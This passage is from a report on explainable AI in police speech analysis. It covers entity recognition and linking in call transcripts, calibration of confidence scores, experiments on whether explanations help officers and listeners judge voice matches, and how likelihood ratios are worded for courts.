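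An explanation that has passed such checks can help an investigator decide which passages to replay. If a highlighted passage contains a ringing tone or another person's voice, the analyst should remove that passage and rerun the comparison. If it contains a clear vowel, the likelihood ratio stays the same, however reasonable the heatmap looks.

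## How can a tool show why it marked a word as a person, place or time?

An officer who clicks on "Pavel" in the transcript and asks how the software identified this person may want to know why it treats the word as a person's name, or which Pavel the callers are talking about. These are separate tasks, and even a good explanation of the first doesn't show which Pavel is meant.

### From words to labels

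A named entity recogniser gives every word a label. In a common scheme, B marks the first word of an entity, I marks any further words in it, and O marks everything else. In "Tell Pavel to be in Brno at nine", the correct labels are B-person for "Pavel", B-location for "Brno", B-time for "nine" and O for the rest. If the sentence ended with "nine thirty", "thirty" would be I-time.

Autocrime uses a version of RoBERTa, a neural network that learned patterns of language from large amounts of text. For each word, the network produces a list of numbers that depends on the word and the words around it. A final step turns these numbers into a score for each possible label, and the word normally gets the label with the highest score. "Paris" can therefore be labelled a person in "Paris is late again" and a location in "I'm driving to Paris".

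Researchers usually measure recognisers with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the software's marks that are correct) and recall (the share of the real entities that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a transcript contains 160 entities and the software marks 100, of which 80 are correct, precision is 80%, recall is 50% and F1 is about 62%.

The network may have learned that "Pavel" is a name, or it may infer this from the surrounding words, "Tell … to be in Brno". It can't have learned a name that was missing from its training data. *Random Splitting Negatively Impacts NER Evaluation* (Babl, Hennen and colleagues, 2025) tested three recognisers and found F1 scores 2% to 10% lower for such names. Criminals' nicknames are likely to be among them, so standard test scores probably overstate how well a tool will work for police.

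Automatic transcripts of speech often lack clues such as capital letters and punctuation. In "tell mark to wait", for example, the name looks like an ordinary word. Madikeri and colleagues therefore trained Autocrime's recogniser to depend less on these clues.

### Which Pavel?

Entity linking means finding the person or thing behind a name. *Leveraging the Power of Large Language Models in Entity Linking* (2025) defines it as connecting an ambiguous mention with a specific entry in a knowledge base. The software typically collects candidates with a matching name, ranks them using the surrounding text, and picks one or reports no match.

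*GPTKB 2.0* (2026) describes a display that shows every candidate the software considered. In its example, one text mentions Mercury twice. The planet is the more common meaning, with 53 recorded uses against 16 for the Roman god, but the software chooses the god for one of the mentions because of the context. *DBLPLink 2.0* (2025), which links names in questions about academic publications, also shows a score for each candidate and the stored fact that contributed most to it.

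A police version could list three men called Pavel from the case file and show that only one had lived in Brno. This would be more useful than colouring the name, because the officer could check the address and look for a fourth Pavel. The list would need a "no match" option, since many people callers mention will not be in any file. It could also get long. When *CADEL* (2026) searched the public database Wikidata for names from Japanese administrative documents, a single name returned up to about 80 entries.

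Autocrime has the narrower task of sorting the names into callers and third parties. It relies mainly on rules near the start of a call, where people tend to greet each other by name. After that, it uses a second model that links pronouns to names, so that "he" in "he'll bring the car" refers back to Pavel. An explanation could show this chain of words. The officer could then see that Pavel is not on the line, but not who he is.

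Another tool in Autocrime looks for the same person in two networks, such as one built from calls and one from social media. It compares names, nicknames and usernames, giving more weight to rarer words, and picked the right match 75% of the time in the project's test. The reason for a match would be easy to state ("both use the nickname Shorty"), and an officer could see that the match might be wrong because two people can share a nickname.

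### Highlighted words and similar examples

Software can explain a label by highlighting the words that influenced it most. The methods resemble those used to make heatmaps of sound, but the result is easier to read because the highlighted parts are words.

In *Explanation-Guided Medical Named Entity Recognition with Stability and Boundary Awareness*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, on Chinese texts about a skin disease. They made small changes to the text and checked whether the words kept the same order of importance. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, SHAP scored 0.90 and LIME 0.88. SHAP also put more weight on the first and last words of each entity.

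Both methods are fairly stable by this measure, but a stable explanation is not necessarily faithful. A method scores higher on the study's other measures when it gives weight to the entity itself, so a display that highlighted only "Pavel" could score well without showing an officer anything about the context. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers can assess faithfulness only indirectly, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

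An officer could learn more by editing the sentence. If the officer replaces "Pavel" with a made-up word such as "Zorvik" and the tool still labels it a person, the context is enough to produce the label. If the tool still labels "Pavel" a person in a sentence that could equally be about a parcel, the word itself is enough. Both may be true, in which case no single word is the reason for the label.

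The tool could instead show similar sentences that people have already labelled, such as "Ask Tomas to come to Prague". *LLMs are Better Than You Think* (2025) describes choosing such sentences by the words they share with the new one and by their overall meaning. A language model can then use them as examples when it labels the new sentence. In *Using an LLM to Tackle Difficult Cases in NER for Nepali Tweets* (2026), F1 was about 58 without examples, 63 with 40 random examples and 67 with 40 similar ones.

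These examples affect the results on average, so showing them to the user reveals part of what the model used. It does not show which of the 40, if any, affected the label for a particular name. If the tool searches for similar sentences only after it has chosen the label, they illustrate the label and may not have influenced it. Sentences from earlier police cases would also raise confidentiality problems.

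The simplest reason a tool can give is that the word matches a name list. If a rule marks every word on a list of first names as a person, "Pavel is on the list" is a complete and faithful explanation. The same explanation is misleading if a neural network chose the label and the tool looked up the list afterwards.

### Confidence values

A display might show a confidence value beside a name, such as "person, 96%". *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (Chaganti, 2026) tested these values for three versions of GLiNER, a compact recogniser, on news, social media posts and long articles. When one correct and one incorrect label were picked at random, the correct one had the higher confidence 76% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the values are useful for deciding which labels to check first.

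A tool's confidence scores are poor estimates of how likely its labels are to be right. Stated confidence was always higher than actual accuracy, by an average of 24 to 47 percentage points. With a gap of 40 points, labels marked "90%" would be right about half the time. A simple correction roughly halved the gap. *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction* (2026) reports a smaller improvement for a different system, from 33 points to 23.

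Chaganti also found that the model's confidence was almost unrelated to how many of the names in a text were new to it. An officer therefore could not rely on a low confidence value to flag an unfamiliar nickname.

Unfamiliar text makes matters worse. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, trained a recogniser on about 1,000 sentences from company filings and then tried it elsewhere:

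| Test text | F1 | Chance that a correct label has higher confidence than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Company filings | 70.3% | 92% |
| Financial news | 38.3% | 63% |
| General tweets | 24.1% | 62% |

The confidence values were least useful where the recogniser made the most mistakes. Intercepted calls may differ from a recogniser's training text as much as tweets differ from company filings, so a police force would need to test the confidence values on its own kind of transcript.

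Zheng and colleagues also ran a small language model five times on each sentence, with some randomness, and counted how often it gave each label. These votes matched actual accuracy much better than the model's own probabilities did. But on news and tweets, the labels with the most votes were less reliable than some with fewer, so a label the model gives all five times can still be wrong.

### Reasons in words

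Language models can also write out their reasons. In *A Reasoning Paradigm for Named Entity Recognition*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to analyse a sentence before labelling it. Another language model wrote the training examples. The researchers kept an example only if its reasoning justified every label and a third model rated it at least 9 out of 10 for coherence, logic and factual accuracy.

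Average F1 rose from 60.6 to 63.0 when a small version of the model wrote its reasons before its labels. A further round of training, which rewarded correct labels and correctly formatted answers, added 2.1 points. These gains suggest that the extra text helps the model, but neither reward depended on whether the stated reasons determined the label. A model could write "Pavel is a person because someone is to tell him something" even if it would have labelled "Pavel" a person in any sentence.

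*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) presents a way to test whether a language model's explanation matches what influenced its answer. A second language model changes one fact in the input, and the researcher checks whether the answer changes. The researcher can then compare the facts that affected the answer with those the explanation presents as important. On medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer. The same test would suit entity labels, where changing one word is easy.

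In entity linking, written reasoning can change a language model's choice, sometimes for the worse. *LELA* (2026) gives examples of a model correcting a wrong first choice, and another in which it "overthinks" and rejects a correct one. *Harnessing Deep LLM Participation for Robust Entity Linking* (2025) traces three of its four types of error to reasoning that is too detailed, so a longer explanation does not necessarily mean a safer match for an officer to rely on.

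### How errors accumulate

All these explanations start from the transcript. On Autocrime's role-played test calls, the transcript was the biggest source of trouble:

| Task | Human transcript | Automatic transcript | Automatic, with expected names supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity recognition, English (F1) | 82.8% | 39.7% | 43.2% |
| Entity recognition, German (F1) | 70.1% | 27.9% | 30.6% |
| Sorting names into callers and third parties (accuracy) | 74.8% | 71.6% | 75.3% |

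The English score falls by 43 points even though the software gets fewer than three in ten words wrong. Errors affect names more than ordinary words because many names are rare, and a single wrong word can remove an entity completely.

Supplying expected names in advance helps a little. Madikeri and colleagues gave the speech-to-text software 55 words to favour and checked the English transcripts before any entity recognition. The number of correct entities in the transcripts rose from 598 to 640, and the number of false ones rose from 98 to 108. Nearly half of the entities, 557, were still missing.

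Scores also varied widely around the average. The F1 score rose from 15.4% to 20.6% for person names, from 44.0% to 47.9% for locations, and only from 78.4% to 78.8% for times. Times already scored well, probably because words like "nine" are common. The transcripts were weakest on person names, which are often what investigators care about most. The overall word error rate did not improve, so it would be a poor guide to whether the names are right.

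The third row of the table leaves out every name that the earlier steps missed, so it understates how much is lost with an automatic transcript. Suppose callers mention 100 people. With a human transcript, the recogniser finds 80 of them and the software sorts 75% of those correctly, which leaves 60. With an automatic transcript, the recogniser finds 20 and the software sorts 72% of those correctly, which leaves about 14. Sorting accuracy drops by only 3 points, but the number of correctly sorted names falls by more than three quarters. The 75.3% in the last column does not show that the automatic transcript is better than the human one, because the software was sorting a different set of names.

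A line in the graph from a caller to "Pavel" also depends on the voice match and on the separation of the two speakers. If four steps were each right 90% of the time and their errors were unrelated, all four would be right about 66% of the time. In practice, a bad telephone connection can cause errors in every step at once. The errors are then concentrated in certain calls, so more of the other calls have none, but an officer working on a bad call should expect several. The project mostly measured its steps one at a time, and its published results do not include how often a complete line in the graph is right.

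### When nobody said the name

Suppose the woman says "I'm seeing Marek at nine" in a later call, and the software writes "I'm seeing market at nine". The recogniser leaves "market" unmarked, so no new point appears in the graph, and a search for Marek finds nothing. Explanations of the tool's labels can't reveal this mistake, because "market" has no label.

The speech-to-text system might instead write "I'm seeing Mark at nine" when nobody said "Mark". The recogniser marks "Mark" as a person with 97% confidence, and every explanation supports it. The tool highlights "seeing", and removing that word does lower the confidence. A similar labelled sentence is "I'm meeting Tom at six". Mark is on the list of first names. A language model generates the explanation that "Mark" must be a person because the speaker plans to meet someone and gives a time. All of this is true of the transcript, and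 the explanation may be fully faithful to the recogniser, but none of it reveals the transcription error.

Linking could then match the wrong name to the wrong person. If the case file contains a garage owner called Mark, the software may link the name to him and list two other Marks as rejected matches. Marek would not be on the list if the search started from the spelling "Mark".

The recogniser's 97% applies only if the speech-to-text software transcribed the word correctly. Suppose that software gave "Mark" a probability of 40%, "Marek" 35% and "market" 25%. If these probabilities were well calibrated and the recogniser would be equally confident about either name, the probability that the woman named a person is 0.75 × 0.97, or about 73%, and the probability that she named someone called Mark is 0.40 × 0.97, or about 39%. A display reading "Mark, or possibly Marek or market" would help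 the officer more than any of the explanations of the label. Autocrime's software already compares alternative sentences to choose one, so it has much of what such a display would need.

Supplying "Marek" in advance could correct this transcript, but it could also make the software write "Marek" when someone in another call says "market". If the officer supplied the name because they already suspected Marek, finding it in a transcript is not fully independent support for the suspicion. The tool should therefore keep the list of supplied names with the transcript and mark every word changed by the list.

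### Following the trail back to the call

The remaining kind of explanation is a link to the recording. An officer would start from the point called "Mark" in the graph, open the label, read the sentence around it and play the few seconds of audio in which the software recognised the name. Only this kind of explanation could reveal the mistake about Marek.

The newer display provides parts of this trail by offering the transcript and a playback button for each line in the graph. But Autocrime merges repeated entities into one list per call. To complete the trail, the tool would have to store each occurrence separately with its start and end times, so that an officer doesn't have to search a 20-minute call for one word.

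Playing ten seconds of audio for each of the 1,293 entities in the English test calls would take about three and a half hours. An officer could instead check just the names that affect a decision, starting with those where the speech-to-text software had a close alternative. It may be better for a colleague to write down what they hear before seeing the transcript, because reading "Mark" first may lead them to hear it.

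The officer can use the audio to check whether someone said the word, whether it referred to a person, which caller said it and whether the person named was on the line. If the recording is poor, even careful listeners may disagree about the word. The officer also cannot tell from the recording who Marek is, whether that is his real name, or whether the woman was telling the truth.

The trail also covers only the names that the software found. To find names that the software missed, an officer has to listen to passages without any marks. Listening to a random sample of these passages would at least give an estimate of how many names are missing.

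A tool also needs to record the corrections an officer makes and the reasons for them. *ROXANNE Research Platform* (Fabien, Parida and colleagues) describes an early version of the platform in which, after an officer merges two speakers in the graph, the software combines their voice models the next time it runs. If the officer merged them because both transcripts contained "Hi, Mark", but one caller had actually said "Marek", the transcription error would change later voice comparisons. Correcting the word would not separate the voices again unless the tool had recorded why the officer merged them.

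If investigators only need a lead, hearing "Marek" clearly in the call may be enough to justify looking for him. If the prosecution wants to use the call as evidence, someone competent in the language should transcribe the passage from the audio, and it then hardly matters why the software coloured the word. The prosecution would still need other evidence that the Marek in the call is the man in court.

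## Do explanations help users tell right results from wrong ones?

An officer who has read the explanation of a match and played the recording still has to decide whether to act on the match. Trust is the officer's attitude to the tool, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is whether the officer accepts the match. It is appropriate when the officer accepts right matches and rejects wrong ones. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, place appropriate reliance between stubborn rejection and complacent acceptance.

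Explanations can raise trust and reliance without making reliance more appropriate. Suppose, in an invented test, speaker recognition software proposes 100 matches and 90 of them are right. An officer judges them with and without explanations:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right matches accepted (of 90) | 72 | 81 |
| Wrong matches accepted (of 10) | 4 | 8 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 78 | 83 |

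With explanations, the officer makes more correct decisions but also accepts twice as many wrong matches. The officer's acceptance rate rises from 80% to 90% for right matches and from 40% to 80% for wrong ones, so the officer accepts more matches overall but is worse at telling right from wrong. Accepting more matches increases the number of correct decisions here because nine matches in ten are right. Accepting all 100 without looking would give 90 correct decisions. If only half the matches were right, the same acceptance rates would give 70 correct decisions without explanations and 55 with them.

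The explanations add nine true leads and four false ones, so they do more harm than good if acting on a false match is more than 2.25 times as harmful as missing a true one. A false match probably is that harmful if it leads to tapping a stranger's telephone, but may not be if it leads to replaying a call.

Studies that measure only trust or total reliance cannot detect this problem. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which explanations increased trust. *Humans in XAI* (2024) reports that explanation strategies increased reliance in decisions under uncertainty. The officer in the table would also show higher reliance, and perhaps higher trust.

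### Experiments with police officers

In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested 124 Dutch police officers with a mock-up of a system that the Dutch police were developing. The officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and had to help close off the area around each crime. The system predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two locations, and the officer chose where to go. The researchers varied whether the recommendation agreed with the officer's professional intuition and whether it came with a simple explanation that gave reasons for preferring one location to the other.

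Officers trusted and followed the advice that agreed with what they already thought. Explanations did not affect their trust. Selten and colleagues conclude that the officers showed confirmation bias, a preference for information that fits an existing belief, rather than automation bias. This helps when the officer's intuition is right and the system is wrong, but it also means that correct advice may not change a mistaken officer's mind.

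The experiment varied whether the advice agreed with the officer, not whether it was correct, so it does not measure appropriate reliance. Some preference for advice that agrees with a prior belief is reasonable, because the probability that a match is right depends on the prior odds as well as the voice evidence. An officer who more readily accepts a match supported by location data is weighing the evidence correctly. The preference becomes a bias when the prior belief is only a hunch, or when the officer counts the same evidence twice.

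The results only partly apply to speaker recognition. Officers know from experience how offenders flee, but few have any intuition about whether two speaker embeddings should match. With less knowledge to check the software against, they might defer to it more. Or they might rely on their theory of the case, and accept a match if it points to the man they already suspect.

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, came closer to measuring appropriate reliance with the predictive policing study whose participants disagreed about written and visual explanations. In each of eight rounds, 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people without police experience read investigation notes, chose where to send a patrol, saw an AI assistant's choice and then made a final decision. Depending on their group, they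 saw no explanation, a written one, a visual one or both. The explanations gave a confidence score, the weight of each factor and a similar past case.

No form of explanation improved any measure of appropriate trust in either group. The retired officers chose correctly in about four rounds out of eight and the others in about three. The assistant was right in four rounds and the investigation notes in five, so a person who always followed the notes would have done better than either group's average.

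Among the retired officers, trust averaged 61 with the combined explanation and 41 with the other versions, on a scale from −100 to 100, but the combined explanation did not improve their decisions. There were only about three officers per version, so the difference in trust could easily be due to differences between individual officers. The larger group showed no such difference in trust, although its members found the visual and combined versions more useful than no explanation. Twelve of them said they just accepted the assistant's answer when an explanation was hard to follow, which is a good reason to keep technical detail off an investigator's screen.

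The study is weak evidence about voice matches. The researchers decided in advance which location would count as correct, because nobody could know where a patrol would have been most useful. Participants may therefore have had little chance of spotting a wrong answer, however good the explanation was. A voice match, by contrast, has a true answer, and the officer can replay the recordings. The finding that people can like an explanation and still decide no better with it is more likely to apply to voice matches.

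Bruijnes and colleagues draw on research at the Netherlands Police Lab for Artificial Intelligence to propose a model of when officers rely on AI appropriately. They treat explanation as one of several influences on a decision, alongside characteristics of the person and the task. Ideally, an explanation gives the officer reasons to follow the advice, reject it or cross-check it. Cross-checking suits a voice lead because an unsure officer can look for another call or a location record before doing anything that affects the suspect. The model is useful for choosing what to test, but the chapter's examples do not test voice explanations.

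### What forensic examiners know before they look

Forensic specialists can also be influenced by what they expect to find. Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror gave digital forensic examiners the same evidence file but different background information. According to Criminal Legal News, 53 examiners from eight countries took part, and the scenario was a leak of confidential information. The Justice Gap, a magazine about law and justice, reports that examiners whose background information suggested innocence recorded the fewest observations, while those whose information suggested guilt recorded the most.

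The experiment used computer files and no AI explanations, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for voice. But if an officer tells a practitioner that the suspect has already confessed, the practitioner may find a list of shared voice features more convincing. A laboratory can reduce this risk by withholding news of the confession until the practitioner has fixed the settings, run the comparison and written down the result.

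The tool itself may also influence users. *Tool induced biases?* (Andersen, Sunde and Porter, 2025) addresses misleading presentation of data as a possible source of bias in digital forensic analysis. This could happen with voices too, because a doubtful grouping of calls in Autocrime's graph looks the same as a strong one. Adding a paragraph of reasons could make the doubtful grouping seem even more certain. Drawing it with a broken line might be more useful, because the officer would see the doubt before opening any explanation.

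### Can an officer check a voice match by ear?

Basu, Bali and colleagues (2022), in *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts – Part I*, tested how well people without training can catch a wrong match by listening. They recruited 169 people with university degrees to stand in for judges: 53 from Australia, 61 from the United States and Canada, and 55 Spanish speakers. All the recordings were of men speaking Australian English.

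Each listener judged 61 pairs of recordings, 31 from the same speaker and 30 from different speakers. One recording in each pair imitated a telephone call with other voices in the background, and the other a police interview in an echoing room with ventilation noise. Each recording lasted about 15 seconds, and listeners could replay it. They then typed how many times more likely the properties of the voices were if the speakers were the same than if they were different, or the reverse. The researchers could then compare these answers directly with the likelihood ratios from the E3 Forensic Speech Science System, the laboratory system described at the beginning.

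Every listener did worse than the system, which had a Cllr of 0.42 compared with 0.51 for the best listener. Of the 169 listeners, 104 had a Cllr of 1 or more, which is no better than giving a likelihood ratio of 1 every time. Knowing the language and accent helped somewhat. 57% of the Australians scored this badly, compared with 75% of the Spanish speakers. When the researchers counted only whether an answer favoured the correct conclusion, the system was correct 87% of the time and again did better than every listener.

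The listeners also misjudged their own ability. Most of the Australians overestimated how many pairs they would get right, some by a lot. About half rated themselves lower after the test than before, even though nobody had told them their results. An officer who feels sure after playing one pair of calls would not have even the experience of taking a test to learn from.

More than 90% of the listeners leaned towards "different speakers" compared with the system. Basu and colleagues first suspected that the recording conditions were responsible, because a noisy call and an echoing interview make the same man sound like two different speakers. Basu, Weber and colleagues (2023) tested this in two ways in *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts – Part II*. They warned a new group of 53 North Americans that the recording conditions would make the voices sound more different than they were.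 They also gave clean versions of the same speech to another 51 North Americans and 55 Australians.

Neither change reduced the bias. The warned listeners leaned towards "different speakers" at least as much as the unwarned ones. The clean recordings made people more accurate overall but, if anything, more biased. The researchers point to similar results from experiments by Nadine Lavan and colleagues, in which people sorted 30 short clips into piles, one for each speaker they thought they heard. The clips came from only two speakers, but the median number of piles was between 4 and 14, depending on the voices. An officer who regroups Autocrime's calls by ear might therefore split one speaker into several.

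These experiments gave listeners no information about a case, so they cannot show whether hearing that a man is the chief suspect would cancel the bias, reverse it or have no effect. The digital forensics experiment suggests that such information could matter, but this still needs to be tested on voices, using the same kind of recordings.

Groups do better than individuals. Bali, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts – Part III*, asked 23 groups of Australians, mostly with fewer than twelve members, to discuss 12 of the pairs by video and agree on an answer. Five groups did better than the system. However, the comparison disadvantaged the system because the researchers chose pairs that covered the full range of its outputs, which gave its errors more weight than usual. Its Cllr on these 12 pairs was 0.60, while randomly chosen sets of 12 pairs most often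 gave about 0.41.

| Condition | People | System's Cllr | Best human Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor recordings, listening alone | 169 individuals | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Clean recordings, listening alone | 106 individuals | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Poor recordings, discussed in a group | 23 groups | 0.60 | 0.38 |

Trained listeners may be better. Basu and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons in which forensic practitioners using phonetic methods matched or outperformed an automatic system, but most investigators do not have that training.

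The comparison also favours the system in a way that matters for police work, because the researchers had calibrated it on recordings made under the same conditions. Autocrime's developers do not report doing this for their tool. One of the researchers also directs a company that sells forensic voice comparisons, an interest disclosed in the papers. Still, the gap is wide and appears in all three parts of the project, and most of the older studies the researchers review are consistent with it.

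### What listening is still good for

Listening can still be a useful second check, even though people do worse than the software overall. If an officer listens to the same 100 matches and wrongly rejects 40% of the right ones and wrongly accepts 20% of the wrong ones, 54 right matches and 2 wrong ones remain. The share of wrong matches falls from 10% to under 4%, but the officer has also rejected 36 right matches.

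Even that may be too optimistic. The wrong matches an officer sees are the pairs of strangers that the software found most alike, rather than random pairs, and they may sound alike to a person too. If the officer accepted 60% of both the wrong and the right matches, 6 of the 60 accepted matches would be wrong. That is still 10%, so listening would not have reduced the proportion of wrong matches. We cannot learn from an experiment on random pairs which case is closer to the truth.

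Before Basu and colleagues ran their tests, someone had also removed other people's speech, sudden noises and long pauses from the recordings by hand. An investigator's software does this automatically and makes mistakes. Listening to the samples is worthwhile because an officer can easily hear that a supposed sample of a man's voice contains a woman, a ringing tone or a television, even though the officer may be unable to judge whether two similar voices belong to one man. A general impression that "it sounds like him" adds little, and an impression that it doesn't is a poor reason to drop a strong match.

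### Listening with the system's answer on the screen

Basu and colleagues ran one more experiment, which was closer to how a user works with a tool. Another 57 North Americans heard the same poor recordings and also saw the system's likelihood ratio for each pair. They read what a likelihood ratio means, who developed the system and how it performed on 999 same-speaker pairs and 87,480 different-speaker pairs, and they saw a graph of those test results.

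These people did much better than the North Americans who only listened, but none had a lower Cllr than the system alone. The best reached 0.43, against the system's 0.42, by always answering with values close to the system's. Counting only right and wrong answers, one person equalled the system at 87% and one beat it at 89%, a difference of about one pair. Basu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the same pattern, in which ten listeners saw the score of a system they knew well and only one made fewer errors than the system.

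People who listen for themselves seem to give their own impression too much weight, which can make their answer worse. In principle, listening could only help someone who gave that impression the right small weight. Basu and colleagues conclude that a judge should rely on expert evidence from a validated system and not listen for identity at all. Their results support this for systems tested under the conditions of the case, but it would be a mistake to apply it to an officer looking at an uncalibrated match in Autocrime, where nobody knows how much weight the score deserves.

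No group in the experiment saw the likelihood ratios without the written information, so the improvement may be due entirely to the numbers. The information also described the system in general and gave no reasons for any single result. The published measures do not separate the pairs the system got right from those it got wrong. We therefore know that people moved towards the system's answers, but not whether they ever moved away from a wrong one for a good reason.

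### When an explanation could help

Studies in other fields have had mixed results. Mehrotra and colleagues review one experiment in which visual explanations helped people use a classifier's advice appropriately, and another in which listing the features behind a result improved neither reliance nor understanding. Selten and colleagues cite some work in which explanations let users spot a model's mistakes and other work in which they led users to follow wrong advice.

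A plausible reason for the disagreement is that an explanation helps only when it contains something the user can check. If a tool marks "Brno" as a person and highlights the word before it, an officer who knows the city can reject the label. An officer can also hear when the passage behind a voice match is a ringing tone. But if the explanation is that two men have similar pitch and similar *n* sounds, the officer cannot tell how many other men would fit the same description, so the explanation seems to support the match whether it is right or wrong.

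On this view, explanations should help users find contaminated recordings and mislabelled words but help little when two strangers really sound alike. They might even do harm there by making the false match look better supported. This prediction fits the studies above, but none of them tested it on voices.

The effect of an explanation may depend on the user's expertise. Mehrotra and colleagues cite research suggesting that experts criticise explanations more severely and sometimes trust a system too little, while lay users are more likely to trust it too much. A police force could therefore get opposite results if it tested the same display on phonetic specialists and on newly trained investigators.

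### Alternatives to explaining the match

Explanations have to be compared with simpler ways of stopping officers from acting on wrong matches, such as showing how strong the match is. Basu's second group of North Americans used such a value effectively, but it was a calibrated likelihood ratio and they had read how to interpret it. A raw score or an unsupported "91% confident" would not offer the same benefit. Even poorly calibrated values can help officers decide what to check first, as Chaganti's did for named entities.

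The tool can also label a match "unsure" instead of giving an answer. Suppose 70 of the 100 matches pass the threshold by a wide margin, with 2 wrong ones among them, and 30 pass narrowly, with 8 wrong ones. If the tool labels the 30 narrow matches "unsure", the officer can follow up the other 70 and act on only 2 wrong matches, compared with 4 or 8 in the first example. However, 22 right matches now need support from other evidence before anyone acts on them.

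This works only if wrong matches tend to have lower scores. If they were spread evenly across the scores, the "unsure" group would hold 27 right matches and 3 wrong ones, and the label would mostly delay good leads. A laboratory can check this by running the software on recordings of known origin, without recruiting any officers. That is an advantage over explanations, whose value depends on how people respond to them. Officers may still ignore an "unsure" label, so a police force would need a rule about what they may do with such a match.

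Another measure is to make users commit to a judgement before they see the machine's answer. This is a cognitive forcing function, a technique that interrupts a user's routine to make them think. Mehrotra and colleagues cite a study which found that such techniques helped people adjust their trust, and that people do not engage much with explanations by default. Their own participants all chose a location before seeing the assistant's choice and still did poorly. Because they all chose first, the experiment cannot show whether they would have done worse otherwise.

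Officers who judge a voice match before seeing the software's result will often start from the wrong answer, because untrained listeners lean towards "different speakers". The Dutch experiment suggests that officers also prefer advice that confirms what they think. It makes more sense to ask them beforehand about things people can judge well, such as whether the sample contains one voice, whether the speaker is whispering and who the other evidence suggests made the call. For a transcript, it is still sensible to write down the name one hears before reading the software's version.

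A tool could also warn users about conditions in which it often fails. The experiments on whispered speech would justify a note that the tool may not match a whispered call to the right speaker. But a general warning may achieve little, since the warned listeners in Part II were no less biased than the others. They knew in which direction the poor recordings would bias them but not by how much, and the warning was the same for every pair.

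A warning might work better if it applied only to the recording at hand and included an instruction for the officer, such as "Whispered speech: do not rule this speaker out, look for another call". Better still, the laboratory can calibrate the system for conditions such as whispering, so that the officer doesn't have to correct a number by instinct.

### A test that would answer the question

Neither the listener experiments nor the papers on readable systems such as ExPO and PhiNet tested whether giving users the reasons for a voice match helps them reject false matches. Listeners in the experiments received a number without any reasons for it, and the papers on readable systems offer reasons but report no tests with users.

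A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could run a speaker recognition system on calls of known origin and collect matches it proposed, including many false ones. Investigators would then decide whether to drop each match, look for more evidence or ask for a telephone tap. One group would see only the match, a second would also see its likelihood ratio, and a third would see the match, the likelihood ratio and an explanation.

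A fourth group should see the likelihood ratio with an explanation borrowed from a different match. If investigators accepted as many matches with the borrowed explanations as with the real ones, they would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. The researchers would have to report right and wrong matches separately, since a total could hide the problem in the first table. They would also need different kinds of false matches, because an explanation that reveals a match was based on a ringing tone may not help an officer tell two brothers' voices apart.

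## How can a voice match be explained to a judge or jury?

Judges and jurors never see the software at work. They read an expert's report or hear the expert testify, so what they understand depends largely on how the expert words the result. Suppose a laboratory compares the call about Pavel and Brno with the suspect's police interview and gets a likelihood ratio of 200. The expert could present this in several ways:

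| Form | What the court reads or hears |
|---|---|
| Number | "The findings are 200 times more probable if the suspect made the call than if another man with a similar language background made it." |
| Words | "The findings are much more probable if the suspect made the call than if another man with a similar language background made it." |
| Method and test results | "We tested the software on similar recordings of known speakers. Of 500 pairs from the same man, 150 scored at least as high as the pair in this case. Of 10,000 pairs from different men, 10 did." |
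| Demonstration | The expert plays part of the interview, then an artificial voice that a computer has produced from the suspect's speaker embedding. |

If the strength of the voice evidence is given as a number, a juror can combine it with the rest of the case, but the number does not show how well the laboratory tested the system. A verbal description is easier to remember, but the same words could describe a much weaker or stronger result.

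The test results show that recordings of two different people sometimes score this high. They could also confuse jurors, because 150 in 500 is 30% and 10 in 10,000 is 0.1%, and dividing one by the other gives 300 instead of the likelihood ratio of 200. Both figures are right. The 300 comes from counting every score at or above the one in the case, while the likelihood ratio compares how common that particular score is among same-speaker and different-speaker pairs.

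The demonstration gives an impression of what an embedding captures, but not of how strong the match is. None of these versions explains why these two voices scored so high.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

A juror who hears "200 times more probable" may conclude that the odds are 200 to 1 that the suspect made the call, a probability of 99.5%. That juror has committed the prosecutor's fallacy, which is to confuse the probability of the findings if the suspect made the call with the probability that he made the call, given the findings. The two can be very different. For example, nearly every taxi driver has a driving licence, but few people with a licence drive a taxi.

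*A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* suggests giving the court a table of examples with different starting odds. For the invented voice match, it would look like this:

| Odds before the voice evidence | Odds after it | Probability that the suspect made the call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 50 | 2% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| 1 to 10 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 to 1 | 200 to 1 | 99.5% |

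The juror's 99.5% is correct only in the last row, where the other evidence already gave a 50% chance that the suspect was the caller.

The correct and incorrect ways to state a voice match sound alike. "The findings are 200 times more probable if the suspect made the call" is correct, but "it is 200 times more probable that the suspect made the call" is the prosecutor's fallacy. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) addresses attorneys as well as forensic examiners, which is sensible because a lawyer could turn an expert's correct sentence into the wrong one in a closing speech.

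*Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) gives an example in which someone misreads a likelihood ratio of 100 as meaning that the suspect is 100 times more likely to be guilty than innocent. A voice comparison is only evidence about who was speaking. Even if it were certain that the suspect told someone to send Pavel to Brno, the court would still have to decide whether that was part of a crime.

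### Putting the number into words

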